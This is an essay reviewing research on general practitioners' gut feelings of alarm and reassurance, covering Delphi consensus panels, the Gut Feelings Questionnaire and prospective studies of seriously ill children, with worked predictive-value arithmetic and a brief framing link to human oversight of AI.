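# Doctors' gut feelings as a reason to investigate further, and what they imply for human oversight of AI

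## Why general practice takes unexplained alarm seriously

General practitioners (GPs) see patients whom no other doctor has screened, and decide which of them need tests or a specialist. GPs sometimes have what doctors call gut feelings about a patient, which researchers divide into two kinds. The *sense of alarm* is the feeling that something is wrong although specific indications are lacking. Stolper, Van Royen and colleagues (2009) agreed on roughly this definition with a panel of Dutch and Belgian doctors in *Consensus on gut feelings in general practice*. The *sense of reassurance* is the feeling that the patient's course and management are safe, although the diagnosis may be uncertain. Some referral rules now accept a sense of alarm as a sufficient reason for tests, even though doctors are usually expected to give reasons that a colleague could check. The explanation lies mostly in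 the kind of patients GPs see.

### Rare disease, vague symptoms

A full-time GP in England has 6,000 to 8,000 appointments a year, of about ten minutes each, and sees only around eight new cases of cancer. These figures come from *Helping GPs make an early diagnosis of cancer* by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. That is one new case for every 750 to 1,000 appointments. *Time Intervals in the Pathway to Diagnosis of Patients with Cancer* gives a somewhat higher figure for the UK of one new case a month, which is still only one for every 500 or more appointments. Some patients come several times before anyone suspects cancer, so the share of appointments with an undiagnosed cancer patient is higher than these figures, but probably still small.

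Acutely ill children pose the same problem with less time to solve it. Under 1% of the children doctors assess in primary care have a serious illness, according to *Diagnosing serious infections in acutely ill children in ambulatory care*. The rest mostly have viral infections that go away by themselves. A child with early meningitis or sepsis can look much like these children and then get worse very fast.

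Rarity would matter less if the early symptoms were always distinctive. Coughing up blood, for example, points to the lungs, so a GP knows where to send the patient. But Williamson, Behal and colleagues (2026) report in *Cancer risk in patients with four non-specific symptoms* that over half of cancer patients come with non-specific symptoms such as fatigue, weight loss, nausea or abdominal pain. These symptoms can arise from problems in many organs and from many harmless conditions.

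Other counts vary widely, mainly because researchers define the non-specific group differently. *Cross-sectional study using primary care and cancer registration data* (Pearson, Poirier and colleagues, 2020) put only 22% of English cancer patients in this group, because it required every one of a patient's recorded symptoms to be on a fixed list. A single lump or episode of bleeding excluded a patient, even one who also had fatigue or weight loss. The same paper cites studies that used a looser test, counting all patients without alarm symptoms, and found 52% in Denmark and 60% in Norway. For lung cancer alone, *Diagnostic pathways for lung cancer patients in Denmark* gives 48% with non-specific symptoms and 36% with specific ones. So a GP who relied on the textbook warning signs would have little reason to suspect cancer in at least a fifth of the patients who have it, and perhaps in more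 than half.

The same symptoms are also common in people who do not have cancer. One in four patients in general practice reports fatigue, according to Langue, Pinker and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing non-specific symptoms to cancer in general practice*. When patients aged 30 or over first see a GP about fatigue, Williamson and colleagues put the risk of cancer at 2.6% for men and 1.4% for women. NICE generally asks GPs to consider urgent investigation or referral once the risk passes 3%. Fatigue alone reaches that level only in older patients, from about 65 in men and 80 in women. A GP who applies the threshold will therefore usually not refer a tired patient of 50. That decision will usually be right, but the threshold does not help the GP identify the two or three patients in a hundred for whom it is wrong not to refer.

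GPs often have to make this choice without a diagnosis. Dinant, Buntinx and Butler (2007), in *The necessary shift from diagnostic to prognostic research*, point out that general practice is where doctors see disease that has not yet taken a recognisable form, and that much sensible treatment goes ahead without a name for the cause. One of their examples is cough, where history, examination and even an X-ray can hardly distinguish a bacterial infection of the lower airways from a viral one. Another is low back pain, where guidelines advise waiting two to six weeks once the doctor has excluded something serious, since the exact lesion makes little difference to which treatment works. In both cases the useful question is about prognosis, namely whether the patient will come to harm if the doctor waits.

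GPs sometimes deliberately wait to see whether symptoms go away. For *Healthcare professionals' perspectives on diagnostic delay in rare cancers*, Krause, Hoveling and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 professionals, including a Dutch GP who said, "We consciously use time as a diagnostic tool." GPs combine the wait with "safety-netting", telling the patient to come back if the symptoms have not gone in, say, three weeks. That depends on the patient understanding the advice and acting on it. Another interviewee said that testing everyone extensively might miss fewer tumours, or even none, but would also create a lot of unnecessary work, and accepted that doctors who avoid that work will miss some things.

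### What the feeling is like

Doctors sometimes become uneasy about a patient and cannot say why. *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice* (Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues, 2009) reports one such case from discussion groups with Dutch GPs. A patient came in with tightness of the chest. Exertion did not bring it on, and nitroglycerin, a drug that often relieves chest pain from narrowed heart arteries, did not help. The only family history was a younger brother who had once had some heart complaints. The patient was not sweating and seemed very well, but the GP said, "I just didn't trust it." The patient turned out to have had a heart attack. Other doctors in the groups felt the alarm physically, as a faster heartbeat or a tingling in the spine. It could come on suddenly or build up slowly, and it could fade before the patient left. In *GP referral to rapid diagnostic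 centres for non-specific cancer symptoms* (White, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), an English GP described the feeling more plainly: "you know something's not right but you can't put your finger on it". *Diagnosing intuition*, by the philosopher Lanzirotti (2025), draws on clinical literature in which the feeling comes before words and may prompt the doctor to slow down and reason analytically.

The GP with the heart attack patient added that it would not matter now if the next four patients referred turned out to have nothing wrong with them. That may be reasonable, but a doctor is likely to remember the heart attack much longer than the four healthy patients, so even a large collection of such stories cannot show how often the feeling is right. To find out, researchers would have to count both the false alarms, where the doctor felt alarmed but nobody found anything serious, and the sick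 patients about whom the doctor felt nothing.

### Counting hits and false alarms

In an invented example, a GP sees 1,000 patients and has a sense of alarm about 105 of them. Ten of the 1,000 have a serious disease.

| | Serious disease | No serious disease | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sense of alarm | 6 | 99 | 105 |
| No sense of alarm | 4 | 891 | 895 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all patients who have the disease, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The next two measures each use one column of the table. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease for whom the signal is present: 6 of 10, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease for whom the signal is absent: 891 of 990, or 90%.

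During a consultation, a GP knows whether the alarm is there but not whether the patient has the disease. The relevant measure is therefore the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of people with the signal who turn out to have the disease. Here it is 6 of 105, or 5.7%. Although the doctor feels alarm about 60% of the sick patients and only 10% of the healthy ones, about 94 of every 100 alarms are false because there are 99 times as many healthy patients as sick ones.

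The *likelihood ratio* is the factor by which a finding multiplies the odds of disease. For a signal that is present, one divides the sensitivity by the share of healthy people who also show the signal:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 6

Before the GP feels alarmed, the odds that a given patient is seriously ill are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The alarm multiplies these odds by six, to 6 to 99, the two numbers in the top row of the table. The feeling is therefore quite informative, though the patient is still very probably not seriously ill.

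The same doctor, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a higher PPV where serious disease is ten times as common. A difference that large is plausible, since *Diagnosing serious infections in acutely ill children in ambulatory care* assumes that serious infections are five to ten times as frequent in children's emergency departments as in primary care. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would now be seriously ill, and the doctor would feel alarm about 60 of them and about 90 of the other 900. The PPV would be 60 of 150, or 40%. The likelihood ratio would still be six, but it would multiply odds of 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 99.

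GPs can therefore learn very little from a PPV measured in a hospital, and hospital doctors very little from one measured in general practice. The example also simplifies by keeping sensitivity and specificity fixed. In practice both can shift between settings, because the patients are at different stages of illness and the doctors have different experience.

When a disease is very rare, even a useful warning sign leaves its probability very low. In *Features of childhood cancer in primary care*, four or more consultations within three months had a likelihood ratio of 3.9 for cancer, which is fairly high for a simple count of visits. The PPV was still only 0.13 per 1,000, or about one child in 7,700.

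A PPV of 5.7% is high enough to act on by the standards that cancer medicine already uses. NICE's threshold for urgent investigation is a PPV of 3%, meaning that 3 in 100 people with a given set of symptoms have cancer. Few recommendations in the previous guideline went below 5%, and NICE lowered the threshold to find more cancers early. *How GPs communicate the urgent suspected cancer referral pathway to patients* quotes a GP explaining the policy to a patient with only about a 2% chance of cancer: "we'd rather refer 98 and it's normal than miss those two".

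The bottom row of the first table shows that four of the 895 patients who caused no alarm are seriously ill. That is about 0.4%, less than half the average risk, but those four are 40% of all the seriously ill patients. A GP who stopped looking whenever a patient caused no alarm would miss all four.

### Signal, verdict and hold

Whether six correct alarms justify 99 false ones depends on what an alarm leads to. An *escalation signal* is a judgement whose only effect is to start further examination by other tests or other people, as when a GP who is uneasy about a patient's chest pain orders an ECG. A *final verdict* is a judgement that settles what happens to the patient, with no further examination required. For example, a GP who feels sure that a chest pain is harmless may send the patient home with no follow-up. A *temporary hold* is a pause in an action that lasts only until someone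 has finished a review, such as when a ward doctor delays a patient's discharge until a senior colleague has checked the patient.

The same feeling can serve in any of these roles, and the consequences of a mistake depend on which. If the alarm only starts an examination, a false one leads to a test, takes some of a specialist's time and gives the patient a few anxious days. A mistaken hold causes a delay, which may be trivial for a discharge but dangerous for an urgent operation. If the feeling is treated as a verdict, nobody looks again, so nothing in the procedure would reveal a mistake. Reassurance easily becomes a verdict, because a doctor who feels sure has no obvious reason to keep looking. Alarm can become one too, for instance if a surgeon operated solely because of a GP's bad feeling.

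Greenhalgh (2002), in *Intuition and evidence*, describes visiting a 58-year-old man with three days of abdominal pain. The examination was unremarkable, but the man was on long-term steroids, which can mask the signs of serious disease, so Greenhalgh sent him to hospital. That night she told her husband that she had seen a man who was going to die. The hospital staff checked the patient every four hours and his blood tests stayed normal. He died four days later of a strangulated volvulus, a twist of the bowel that cuts off its blood supply. An operation on the GP's feeling alone might have saved him. If surgeons always operated on such feelings, though, then by the numbers in the invented table they would operate on 99 people with no serious disease for every six who had one. The case also shows that escalation can do no better than the examination that follows it, since the GP's alarm achieves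 nothing if the tests come back normal and the doctors stop there.

Which of these roles does the evidence support for a feeling that someone cannot explain? Doctors have had to answer this question for their patients, and people who oversee AI systems face a version of it when a system troubles them and they cannot say why.

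## Focus groups, consensus panels and the questionnaire that measures the feeling

Before researchers could count correct and false alarms, they had to make sure that doctors meant roughly the same thing by a sense of alarm. A Dutch and Belgian group did most of this work. They listened to GPs talking about diagnosis, asked academic GPs to vote on definitions, and used the chosen definitions to write a questionnaire that a doctor can fill in after seeing a patient.

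### What Dutch GPs described

The story of the heart attack patient comes from four discussion groups that Stolper and colleagues held with 28 Dutch GPs. The first three groups included few inexperienced women, so the researchers added a fourth, of seven women who worked part-time and averaged about four years' experience. According to the researchers, the moderator asked about the "non-analytical" side of diagnosis without using the phrase "gut feelings", and every group soon brought it up anyway, which would suggest that Dutch GPs already thought in these terms. However, the discussion script in the same paper mentions gut feelings, so it is unclear how spontaneous the topic was.

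For these GPs, alarm came with distrust of how the illness would develop and a need to act before serious harm occurred. Reassurance was harder to notice. One GP guessed that doctors are unaware of it perhaps 95 times in 100, and the GPs often recognised it only when they looked back. A GP could feel reassured because they were sure what to do, even if the patient was not well. They could feel as reassured sending one patient with chest pain to hospital as sending another home.

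The groups disagreed about how far to trust these feelings. Some GPs saw them as a pitfall and pointed out that the literature contained no evidence for their value. One considered checklists much more valid than a first intuition, and another said the feeling stopped working when a patient made them angry.

One GP referred patients if either the rational arguments or the gut feeling suggested something was wrong, even when the other was reassuring. This rule will catch at least as many sick patients as reasoning alone, because gut feeling can only add referrals, but it will also produce more false alarms. The GP was in effect using alarm as an escalation signal, and had adopted the rule without any figures on how often the feeling was right.

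### Voting on a definition

In a Delphi procedure, experts rate a set of statements, see a summary of each other's ratings and comments, and then rate revised versions until they agree or it is clear that they won't. Stolper and colleagues approached 30 academic GPs in the Netherlands and Belgium, and 27 took part. The GPs rated each statement from 1 (total disagreement) to 9 (total agreement), and the researchers accepted a statement if at least 70% of the panel gave it a 7 or higher. They started with six statements from the discussion groups and added five during the procedure. After four rounds the panel had accepted seven of the eleven.

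Five of the accepted statements are about alarm. Two describe the GP's worry about a bad outcome, and everyone on the panel eventually agreed with both. According to the other three, alarm prompts the GP to think of and weigh explanations that might be serious, the GP should take specific steps to prevent serious harm where possible, and the alarm fades as the diagnosis and the right management become clearer. The remaining two accepted statements define reassurance much as the discussion groups had and describe both feelings as changing during diagnosis.

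So the agreed definition covers both the unease and the start of a search for serious explanations. In their first draft, the researchers wrote that the two feelings had very little to do with forming hypotheses or making diagnoses, and only a third of the panel agreed. The panel later accepted nearly the opposite view of alarm, which makes it hard to dismiss the result as the panel repeating the researchers' own opinion.

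The statement about preventive steps covers more than a search, since "management" can include treatment as well as tests or a referral. The panel was also slower to accept it. Agreement stayed just under 60% for three rounds, then rose to 89% in the fourth. By then the researchers had softened the wording, but the fourth round was also the first in which panel members met, in groups of five to seven, to discuss the statements. It is difficult to know whether the new wording persuaded the doubters or they gave way to their colleagues.

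### What the panel turned down

One rejected statement described alarm as something that a doctor is "unable to express in specific terms". Only 33% and then 42% of the panel agreed with it. The statement also claimed that the feeling comes from the patient's history or examination and that it helps the doctor decide what to do next, so a GP could have voted against it because of any of these claims. The votes therefore do not show that most of these GPs thought they could explain their alarm. Stolper and colleagues treated the statement as an attempt at a comprehensive definition, and they could not get enough agreement on any such definition.

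The vote therefore shows only that being unable to put the feeling into words is not part of the agreed definition. The definition requires that the GP has no specific indications yet. A GP who says "she has never looked like this before" has given a reason of sorts, but it does not point to any particular disease, so the feeling still counts as a sense of alarm.

The other rejections were less clear-cut. One version of the reassurance statement reached 69%, about one vote short in a panel of this size. Another passed with 77% in the second round, then fell to 62% after the researchers added an explanation that confused people, and they withdrew it. The wording probably influenced some of these results as much as the substance did.

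The panel also rejected an opening statement that described alarm and reassurance in terms of how certain the GP is about the prognosis, with only 37% in favour. The researchers then wrote separate statements for the two feelings and concluded that they are not mirror images. Alarm depends on the lack of a diagnosis, while reassurance can come from having one, even if it is bad news for the patient. A GP who feels reassured has therefore not necessarily judged the patient to be healthy. For example, a GP who recognises a broken hip and calls an ambulance may feel entirely reassured, because everything fits and the next step is obvious.

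### The same ideas in France and Spain

A French team repeated the Delphi procedure with translations of the same six starting statements. They drew 34 GPs at random from a list of university teachers, and 29 stayed to the end. After three rounds, the panel had accepted nine statements, most of them close to the Dutch ones. The French GPs put more weight than the Dutch on a mismatch between the patient's complaints and what the doctor observes. They were also warier of reassurance, which they regarded as temporary, and some thought it dangerous for a GP to stop reasoning because of it.

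*Gut feelings in the diagnostic process of Spanish GPs* (Oliva, March and colleagues, 2016) reports on three discussion groups with 20 GPs in Majorca. These doctors also recognised both alarm and reassurance. One said of a patient who "doesn't fit" that if someone asked why, "you wouldn't even dare to tell them why". They saw alarm more as a reason to start looking for a diagnosis than as a reason to manage the patient in a particular way, which put them closer to the French GPs than to the Dutch. Reassurance was much more common than alarm. They used it to avoid unnecessary tests, but relied on being able to see or phone the patient again in a few days.

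The Spanish study is only a partly independent check. Stolper was one of its authors, the moderator's script introduced the idea of gut feelings at the start, and the researchers sorted the answers mainly into categories from earlier studies. They were therefore unlikely to find a very different pair of feelings. The results still suggest that the idea makes sense to doctors working in another language and health system.

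GPs seem to mention reassurance less when nobody asks about it. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research on cancer in *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* and found that GPs rarely mentioned reassurance when describing their own experiences. They suggest that doctors may be reluctant to volunteer that they did nothing about possible cancer symptoms because they felt fine about the patient. Reassurance may also be a smaller part of everyday practice than the Delphi panels made it seem.

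### The questionnaire, item by item

Stolper, Van de Wiel and colleagues (2013), in *Family physicians’ diagnostic gut feelings are measurable*, turned the accepted statements into the Gut Feelings Questionnaire. The original had seven items and was for written cases. Barais, Hauswaldt and colleagues (2017), in *The linguistic validation of the gut feelings questionnaire in three European languages*, give the ten-item version for real consultations:

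| Item | What the doctor states | Subject |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Confidence in the plan or the outcome, because it all adds up | Reassurance |
| 2 | Concern about the patient's health, because something does not add up | Alarm |
| 3 | Intention to consider and compare possibly serious explanations | Alarm |
| 4 | Unease about how things may turn out | Alarm |
| 5 | Need for specific management to prevent serious problems | Alarm |
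| 6 | The chosen course of action, from waiting to referral | Action |
| 7 | Reason for a follow-up or referral sooner than usual | Alarm |
| 8 | The most likely diagnosis, and the one that determines management | Diagnosis |
| 9 | Confidence in the diagnosis that determines management, as a percentage | Diagnosis |
| 10 | Overall feeling: something is wrong, everything fits, or impossible to say or not applicable | Overall judgement |

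The doctor answers items 1 to 5 and item 7 on a five-point scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement.

To count alarms, researchers also need a rule that turns these answers into a yes or no. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* (Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues, 2022) describes one for an eleven-item version that asks the overall question at both the beginning and the end. The researchers counted a sense of alarm if the doctor chose "something is wrong" either time. If the doctor answered "not applicable", they counted an alarm if any of the four ratings for concern, serious explanations, unease and specific management was above 3. They treated reassurance the same way, using the single rating for "it all adds up". They recorded no gut feeling only if the doctor chose "not applicable" both times and no rating was high enough to count.

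This rule makes it easy for a GP to be counted as having a gut feeling. Suppose a GP sees a badly infected wound, answers "not applicable" to the overall question, and agrees that the patient needs specific management. The rule records a sense of alarm, although the GP reported no such feeling and knows what is wrong. Unsurprisingly, Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues found a gut feeling of one kind or the other in 97% of 1,487 consultations.

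The consensus definition requires that specific indications are lacking, but the questionnaire has no item on whether they are. A GP who worries because a patient is coughing up blood can score as alarmed just like one who worries for no clear reason. Accuracy figures from the questionnaire therefore cover both explained and unexplained worry. Asking doctors separately for their clinical impression, the judgement of severity they can explain, would partly solve this. Two of the four alarm ratings are also about what the doctor intends to do, so a finding that alarmed doctors order more tests is partly built into the measurement.

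### How the researchers tested it

Nobody can independently check whether a doctor is having a gut feeling, so Stolper and colleagues tested whether different doctors respond to the same cases in the same way. Five GPs on the project wrote up 15 real cases in which the treating doctor had felt either alarm or reassurance. When 26 GPs rated the cases, most recognised the original feeling in ten but not in the other five, which the researchers labelled ambiguous. The researchers then added one more case of alarm and sent ten cases to each of 49 experienced GPs, without telling them the study was about gut feelings.

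For the clear cases, the GPs' overall judgement had a correlation of 0.72 with the original doctor's feeling, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the ambiguous cases, the correlation was 0.16, which is close to no relation. The GPs' judgements agreed with the earlier sorting into alarm, reassurance and ambiguous cases with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Answers to the different items were also closely related, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 out of a possible 1.

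These figures are respectable for a questionnaire, but GPs can still disagree a lot about individual patients. In one case where the treating doctor had been alarmed, only 4 of 30 GPs felt alarm and 18 felt reassured. In another, where the treating doctor had been reassured, 12 of 26 felt reassured and 10 felt alarmed. Written cases leave out how the patient looked and sounded, and the GPs could not ask questions, so agreement might be better in a real consulting room. The test also used the treating doctor's feeling as the standard, rather than what turned out to be wrong with the patient, so a GP who shared a mistaken feeling would have improved the score.

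The statistical analysis placed alarm and reassurance at opposite ends of a single scale, which seems to contradict the earlier conclusion that they are not mirror images. I doubt this is strong evidence against that conclusion, because only one of the ratings was about reassurance, and a separate scale could hardly have emerged from that alone.

Translating the questionnaire caused further difficulties. Barais and colleagues report that "uneasy feeling" had no natural French equivalent, so French doctors state that they are "bothered". Seven of the twelve French GPs who checked the wording did not understand what "the outcome" meant so early in a diagnosis. Polish GPs cannot refer a patient faster than usual because a national body controls referrals, but the researchers kept the item about faster referral. Doctors in different countries are therefore answering slightly different questions,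 which affects comparisons of how often they feel alarmed.

### What sets the feeling off

Dutch GPs often said that something "does not fit" when a patient differed from the picture they expected, either of the disease or of that particular patient. Friedemann Smith and colleagues found the same thing in their review, which drew on six interview or discussion-group studies, including the one from Majorca. GPs noticed when a patient looked, sat or spoke differently from usual, or came more or less often. One GP in the review described a change of skin colour in some seriously ill patients that was not ordinary anaemia but "just a magnolia colour".

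The Spanish GPs gave more everyday examples. They worried about patients who rarely came in but now said they did not feel too good, and about a woman who used to come alone but now brought her husband and daughter. The feeling could also be set off by a wife's remark that her husband had never been dizzy before, or by a nurse who thought a patient did not look right. In villages, a call at three in the morning was usually a bad sign. A heavy workload made the feeling rarer or easier to miss.

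Most of these cues depend on knowing the patient. In *Hidden systems in primary care cancer detection*, GPs found it easier to follow a gut feeling when they could tell that a patient seemed out of character, and harder when they felt pressure to comply with guidelines. But one study in the 2020 review found that GPs who knew a patient well relied less on gut feelings, perhaps because they had more definite information.

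Ordinary symptoms also played a large part, especially unintentional weight loss, symptoms that had lasted a long time, and several symptoms at once. Friedemann Smith and colleagues therefore leave open whether a gut feeling in such cases is more than recognition of a known warning sign. Doctors rarely record the cues that would distinguish a gut feeling, such as a changed voice or posture, so researchers who work from medical records cannot test them. GPs also do not always mention the feeling in referral letters.

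### Putting the feeling into words

If GPs can name so many triggers afterwards, the feeling may have more structure than it seems to at the time. Lanzirotti argues for this view using the philosophers Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger. Someone who enters a classroom sees a desk at once, without first noticing a flat wooden surface and working out what it is for. This depends on having learned what desks and classrooms are. Similarly, a doctor's intuition can be fast and still contain training, experience and knowledge of the patient, which the doctor may be able to separate out later.

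Lanzirotti applies this to a GP who took a phone call about a three-year-old with diarrhoea who was "behaving strangely". The GP knew the family well, broke off the morning's appointments to visit, and correctly diagnosed meningococcal meningitis. Lanzirotti suggests that the GP may have heard something in the mother's voice, or known that she would not call without good reason. This reconstruction is plausible, but nobody tested which cue prompted the visit. An intuition can also have structure and still be wrong. If doctors learn what counts as normal from their surroundings, they can learn it wrongly, and a patient from an unfamiliar background might seem strange for reasons unrelated to illness.

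Isoda, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), a group of doctors in Japan, propose in *A Reflective Verbalization Strategy to Trigger Alternative Diagnostic Hypotheses* that doctors put the feeling into words while there is still time to act on it. They describe a 30-year-old man with fever, vomiting, diarrhoea and a fast heartbeat. His doctor diagnosed a gut infection, felt that something was wrong with the diagnosis but could not say what, and sent him home. The man came back after losing consciousness and was found to have toxic shock syndrome. Only then could the doctor identify what had caused the unease: the fast heartbeat, slightly rapid breathing and a faint reddening of the skin.

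Their method, DATES, has the doctor compare the patient with the typical picture of the suspected disease in five ways:

- **Degree:** whether a symptom is too severe or too mild.
- **Abandoned:** whether the doctor has set aside an abnormal finding as irrelevant.
- **Time course:** whether the illness is developing as expected.
- **Excess:** whether there are findings that the disease would not explain.
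- **Shortage:** whether findings that the disease should produce are missing.

In one of their cases, a 70-year-old woman seemed to have ordinary pneumonia but then became confused and developed low sodium, so the doctor asked what she had been doing recently. She had visited a hot spring, and tests confirmed Legionnaires' disease. In another, a woman had sudden abdominal pain without the usual signs of a perforated or blocked bowel. The doctor checked the pulses in her legs and found them weak, and a scan showed a ruptured aneurysm of the main artery in the abdomen.

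Isoda and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method improves diagnosis. They drew the five prompts from their own past successes, so their cases cannot show how often the prompts would lead a doctor to pursue the wrong disease. Their main experimental support is a study in which people did better on a shape puzzle after writing that their current approach might not work. The method also requires a suspected disease to compare the patient with, and a GP with a sense of alarm may not yet suspect a particular disease.

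A doctor who has a few minutes loses little by trying to put the sense of alarm into words, and doing so may suggest a more useful test. But dismissing the sense of alarm whenever the doctor can't explain it would be a mistake. The doctor who sent the man with toxic shock home did so partly because he could not interpret his own unease.

### How much the agreement proves

The consensus work lets researchers in different countries ask doctors about roughly the same feeling. But none of the panels compared the feeling with what later happened to patients, so their agreement on what it is like doesn't show that it is accurate.

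The choice of participants also limits what these studies can show about how widely GPs share the concept. For the Dutch discussion groups, university staff suggested GPs who might be interested in reflecting on diagnostic thinking, and the 26 GPs who first rated the written cases came from those groups. The Dutch and Belgian panel consisted of well-known academics. In France, one GP refused to take part because he disagreed with the concept, so the vote did not include his objection. Sceptics are probably more common among ordinary GPs than in these studies, but even a representative panel could not have established that the feeling is accurate.

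*Establishing a European research agenda on "gut feelings" in general practice*, which followed the consensus, still describes little evidence that gut feelings have diagnostic or prognostic value. The GPs in Majorca tended to follow their gut feelings but knew that they remembered their successes better than their failures. One admitted, "I can't tell you if I get it right very much."

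## Prospective studies of acute illness

Prospective studies record the doctor's feeling before anyone knows what happens to the patient. Most of those on acute illness follow children with infections or adults with chest pain, whose outcomes usually become clear within days or weeks.

### Gut feeling and clinical impression in Flemish children

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, analysed 3,890 children in Flanders whom GPs and community paediatricians saw in 2004 for an illness of no more than five days. At the end of each consultation, before any test results arrived, the doctor answered two questions. One asked for a *clinical impression*, meaning whether the illness seemed serious from the history, observation and examination. The other asked about gut feeling, meaning an intuitive feeling that something was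 wrong even if the doctor was unsure why. Asking the questions separately shows what gut feeling adds when the clinical impression is reassuring.

The researchers then looked for children who were hospitalized for at least 24 hours with a serious infection. They found 21, most with pneumonia or a kidney infection. Doctors had reported a gut feeling about 120 children, including 13 of these 21, which gives a positive predictive value of 10.8% and a likelihood ratio of 22.4.

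Most of those 13 correct alarms added little. Eleven of them concerned children whom the doctor had already judged seriously ill, or for whom the clinical impression was missing. The better test is the remaining 3,369 children, whom the doctors had judged not seriously ill:

| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gut feeling present or unsure | 2 | 44 | 46 |
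| No gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

The PPV is 2 of 46, or about 4%, compared with a risk of 0.18% for the whole group. The likelihood ratio is (2 ÷ 6) ÷ (44 ÷ 3,363), or 25.5, which is so high because the doctors rarely had the feeling about healthy children. There were 22 false alarms for each correct one, which seems acceptable if a false alarm only means a second look. But the doctors had no gut feeling about four of the six sick children, and the risk without a gut feeling was still 0.12%.

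These estimates depend on only six seriously ill children. The 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 7.9 to 82.0. One fewer correct alarm would have made the ratio about 13, and one more would have made it 38. Even 7.9 would be a strong signal, so the feeling was probably informative. The share of seriously ill children it would catch (its sensitivity) is much less certain, with an interval from 4% to 100%.

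A correct gut feeling also helps only if the doctor acts on it. Doctors did not refer nine of the 21 seriously ill children at the first visit, although they had a gut feeling about four of them. One of the four was a one-year-old who had been ill for five hours. The doctor suspected an asthma attack, but the child turned out to have pneumonia.

Van den Bruel and colleagues nevertheless advise against sending every such child to hospital, because inexperienced doctors might then fill emergency departments with healthy children. They would make three actions mandatory after a gut feeling: a full and careful examination, advice from a more experienced clinician (by referral if necessary), and carefully worded safety-netting advice for the parents. The proposal treats the feeling as a reason to escalate rather than as a diagnosis, which is about as much as a PPV of 4% could justify.

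### What prompted the feeling

Among the children who did not seem seriously ill, the parents' concern that this illness was different from earlier ones was one of the strongest triggers of a gut feeling, multiplying the odds by 36 (95% interval 12 to 107). The estimated effect of convulsions was larger but very imprecise. Doctors were also more likely to have the feeling if the child had lost weight, breathed fast or did not laugh.

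Some of the results suggest that gut feeling can miss warning signs. A high temperature made no difference to it, although about one in 20 children who come to primary care with a temperature of 40°C or more has a serious infection. Doctors were less likely to have the feeling when a child had diarrhoea, even though diarrhoea can be an early symptom of sepsis. Van den Bruel and colleagues think unexplained diarrhoea in a young child should probably worry doctors more.

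Gut feelings were linked with parental concern partly because the researchers had told the doctors that a gut feeling might come from an unusually anxious mother. But parents' concern is itself informative. According to Van den Bruel and Thompson (2014), in *Research into practice*, it is 14 times more likely in children with a serious infection. Its absence is not very reassuring, however. A systematic review led by Van den Bruel found that parental concern was absent in 46.4% of serious infections, according to Pulse, a news site for doctors.

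Senior doctors had unexplained gut feelings less often. The odds were about 5% lower for each year since graduation, or about 40% lower over ten years. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually learn to include the cues behind these feelings in their ordinary assessment, so fewer feelings remain unexplained. Senior doctors' feelings were no more accurate than those of junior doctors, but with only 21 serious infections, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

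### A decision rule that includes gut feeling

The same group of researchers used the Flemish children to build a decision rule with four questions:

1. Does the doctor feel that something is wrong?
2. Is the child short of breath?
3. Is the temperature above 39.95°C?
4. Does the child have diarrhoea and is he or she between 1 and 2.5 years old?

A yes to any question means the child may have a serious infection and needs further attention. The last two questions happen to cover fever and diarrhoea, signs that the doctors' gut feelings reflected poorly.

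Van den Bruel and Thompson report that the rule had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87% in the original group of children. Rules usually perform best on the data used to build them, so Verbakel, Lemiengre and colleagues (2015), in *Validating a decision tree for serious infection*, tested this one on new patients in Flanders. They recorded 3,147 illness episodes in general practice, and only 11 led to a hospital stay with a serious infection. The rule flagged all 11, including four that the doctors had not identified at the first visit. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 71.5%. None of the 11 children had sepsis or meningitis, so this part of the study could not test the rule on the infections that doctors most fear missing.

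The original rule flagged 23% of the children in general practice. Raising the temperature threshold to 40°C reduced this to 17% without missing any of the 11 children with a serious infection, but 98% of the flagged children still had no serious infection. The researchers chose the new threshold after collecting the data, so it needs further testing. In emergency departments, the original rule had a sensitivity of only about 70% for sepsis and meningitis.

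A rule with so many false alarms is only useful if the next step takes little effort. Under the protocol for this project, *Diagnosing serious infections in acutely ill children in ambulatory care*, flagged children get a bedside blood test for C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation. So the doctor's feeling can start an investigation without sending the child to hospital.

### A larger study with a weaker result

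The main evidence against a special role for gut feeling comes from England, where Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) followed 8,394 children who came to general practices with a cough and a respiratory infection (*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*). After examining each child, a GP or nurse practitioner recorded whether their gut feeling was that something was wrong. They said yes for 20% of the children.

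Of the children who prompted a gut feeling, 1.8% were admitted to hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others. These counts give a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, far below the Flemish figure. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for ordinary findings such as wheeze, vomiting and recession (skin that draws in around the ribs with each breath). After adjustment, the odds of admission were 1.11 times as high with a gut feeling as without one, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.89. The feeling would apparently have added little for a clinician who had carefully noted these signs.

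The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Clinicians in England seem to have used "gut feeling" for almost any sign of significant illness, and crackles in the chest were the strongest trigger. The outcomes differed too, because Turnbull and colleagues counted every admission for a respiratory infection, including croup and viral wheeze. However, they also tested a definition closer to the Flemish one by looking at the 3% of children for whom the clinician had a gut feeling but rated the illness as mild. They still found no clear link with admission, although the interval was wide enough to include a fourfold increase in the odds. In England, more experienced clinicians reported the feeling more often, the reverse of the Flemish result.

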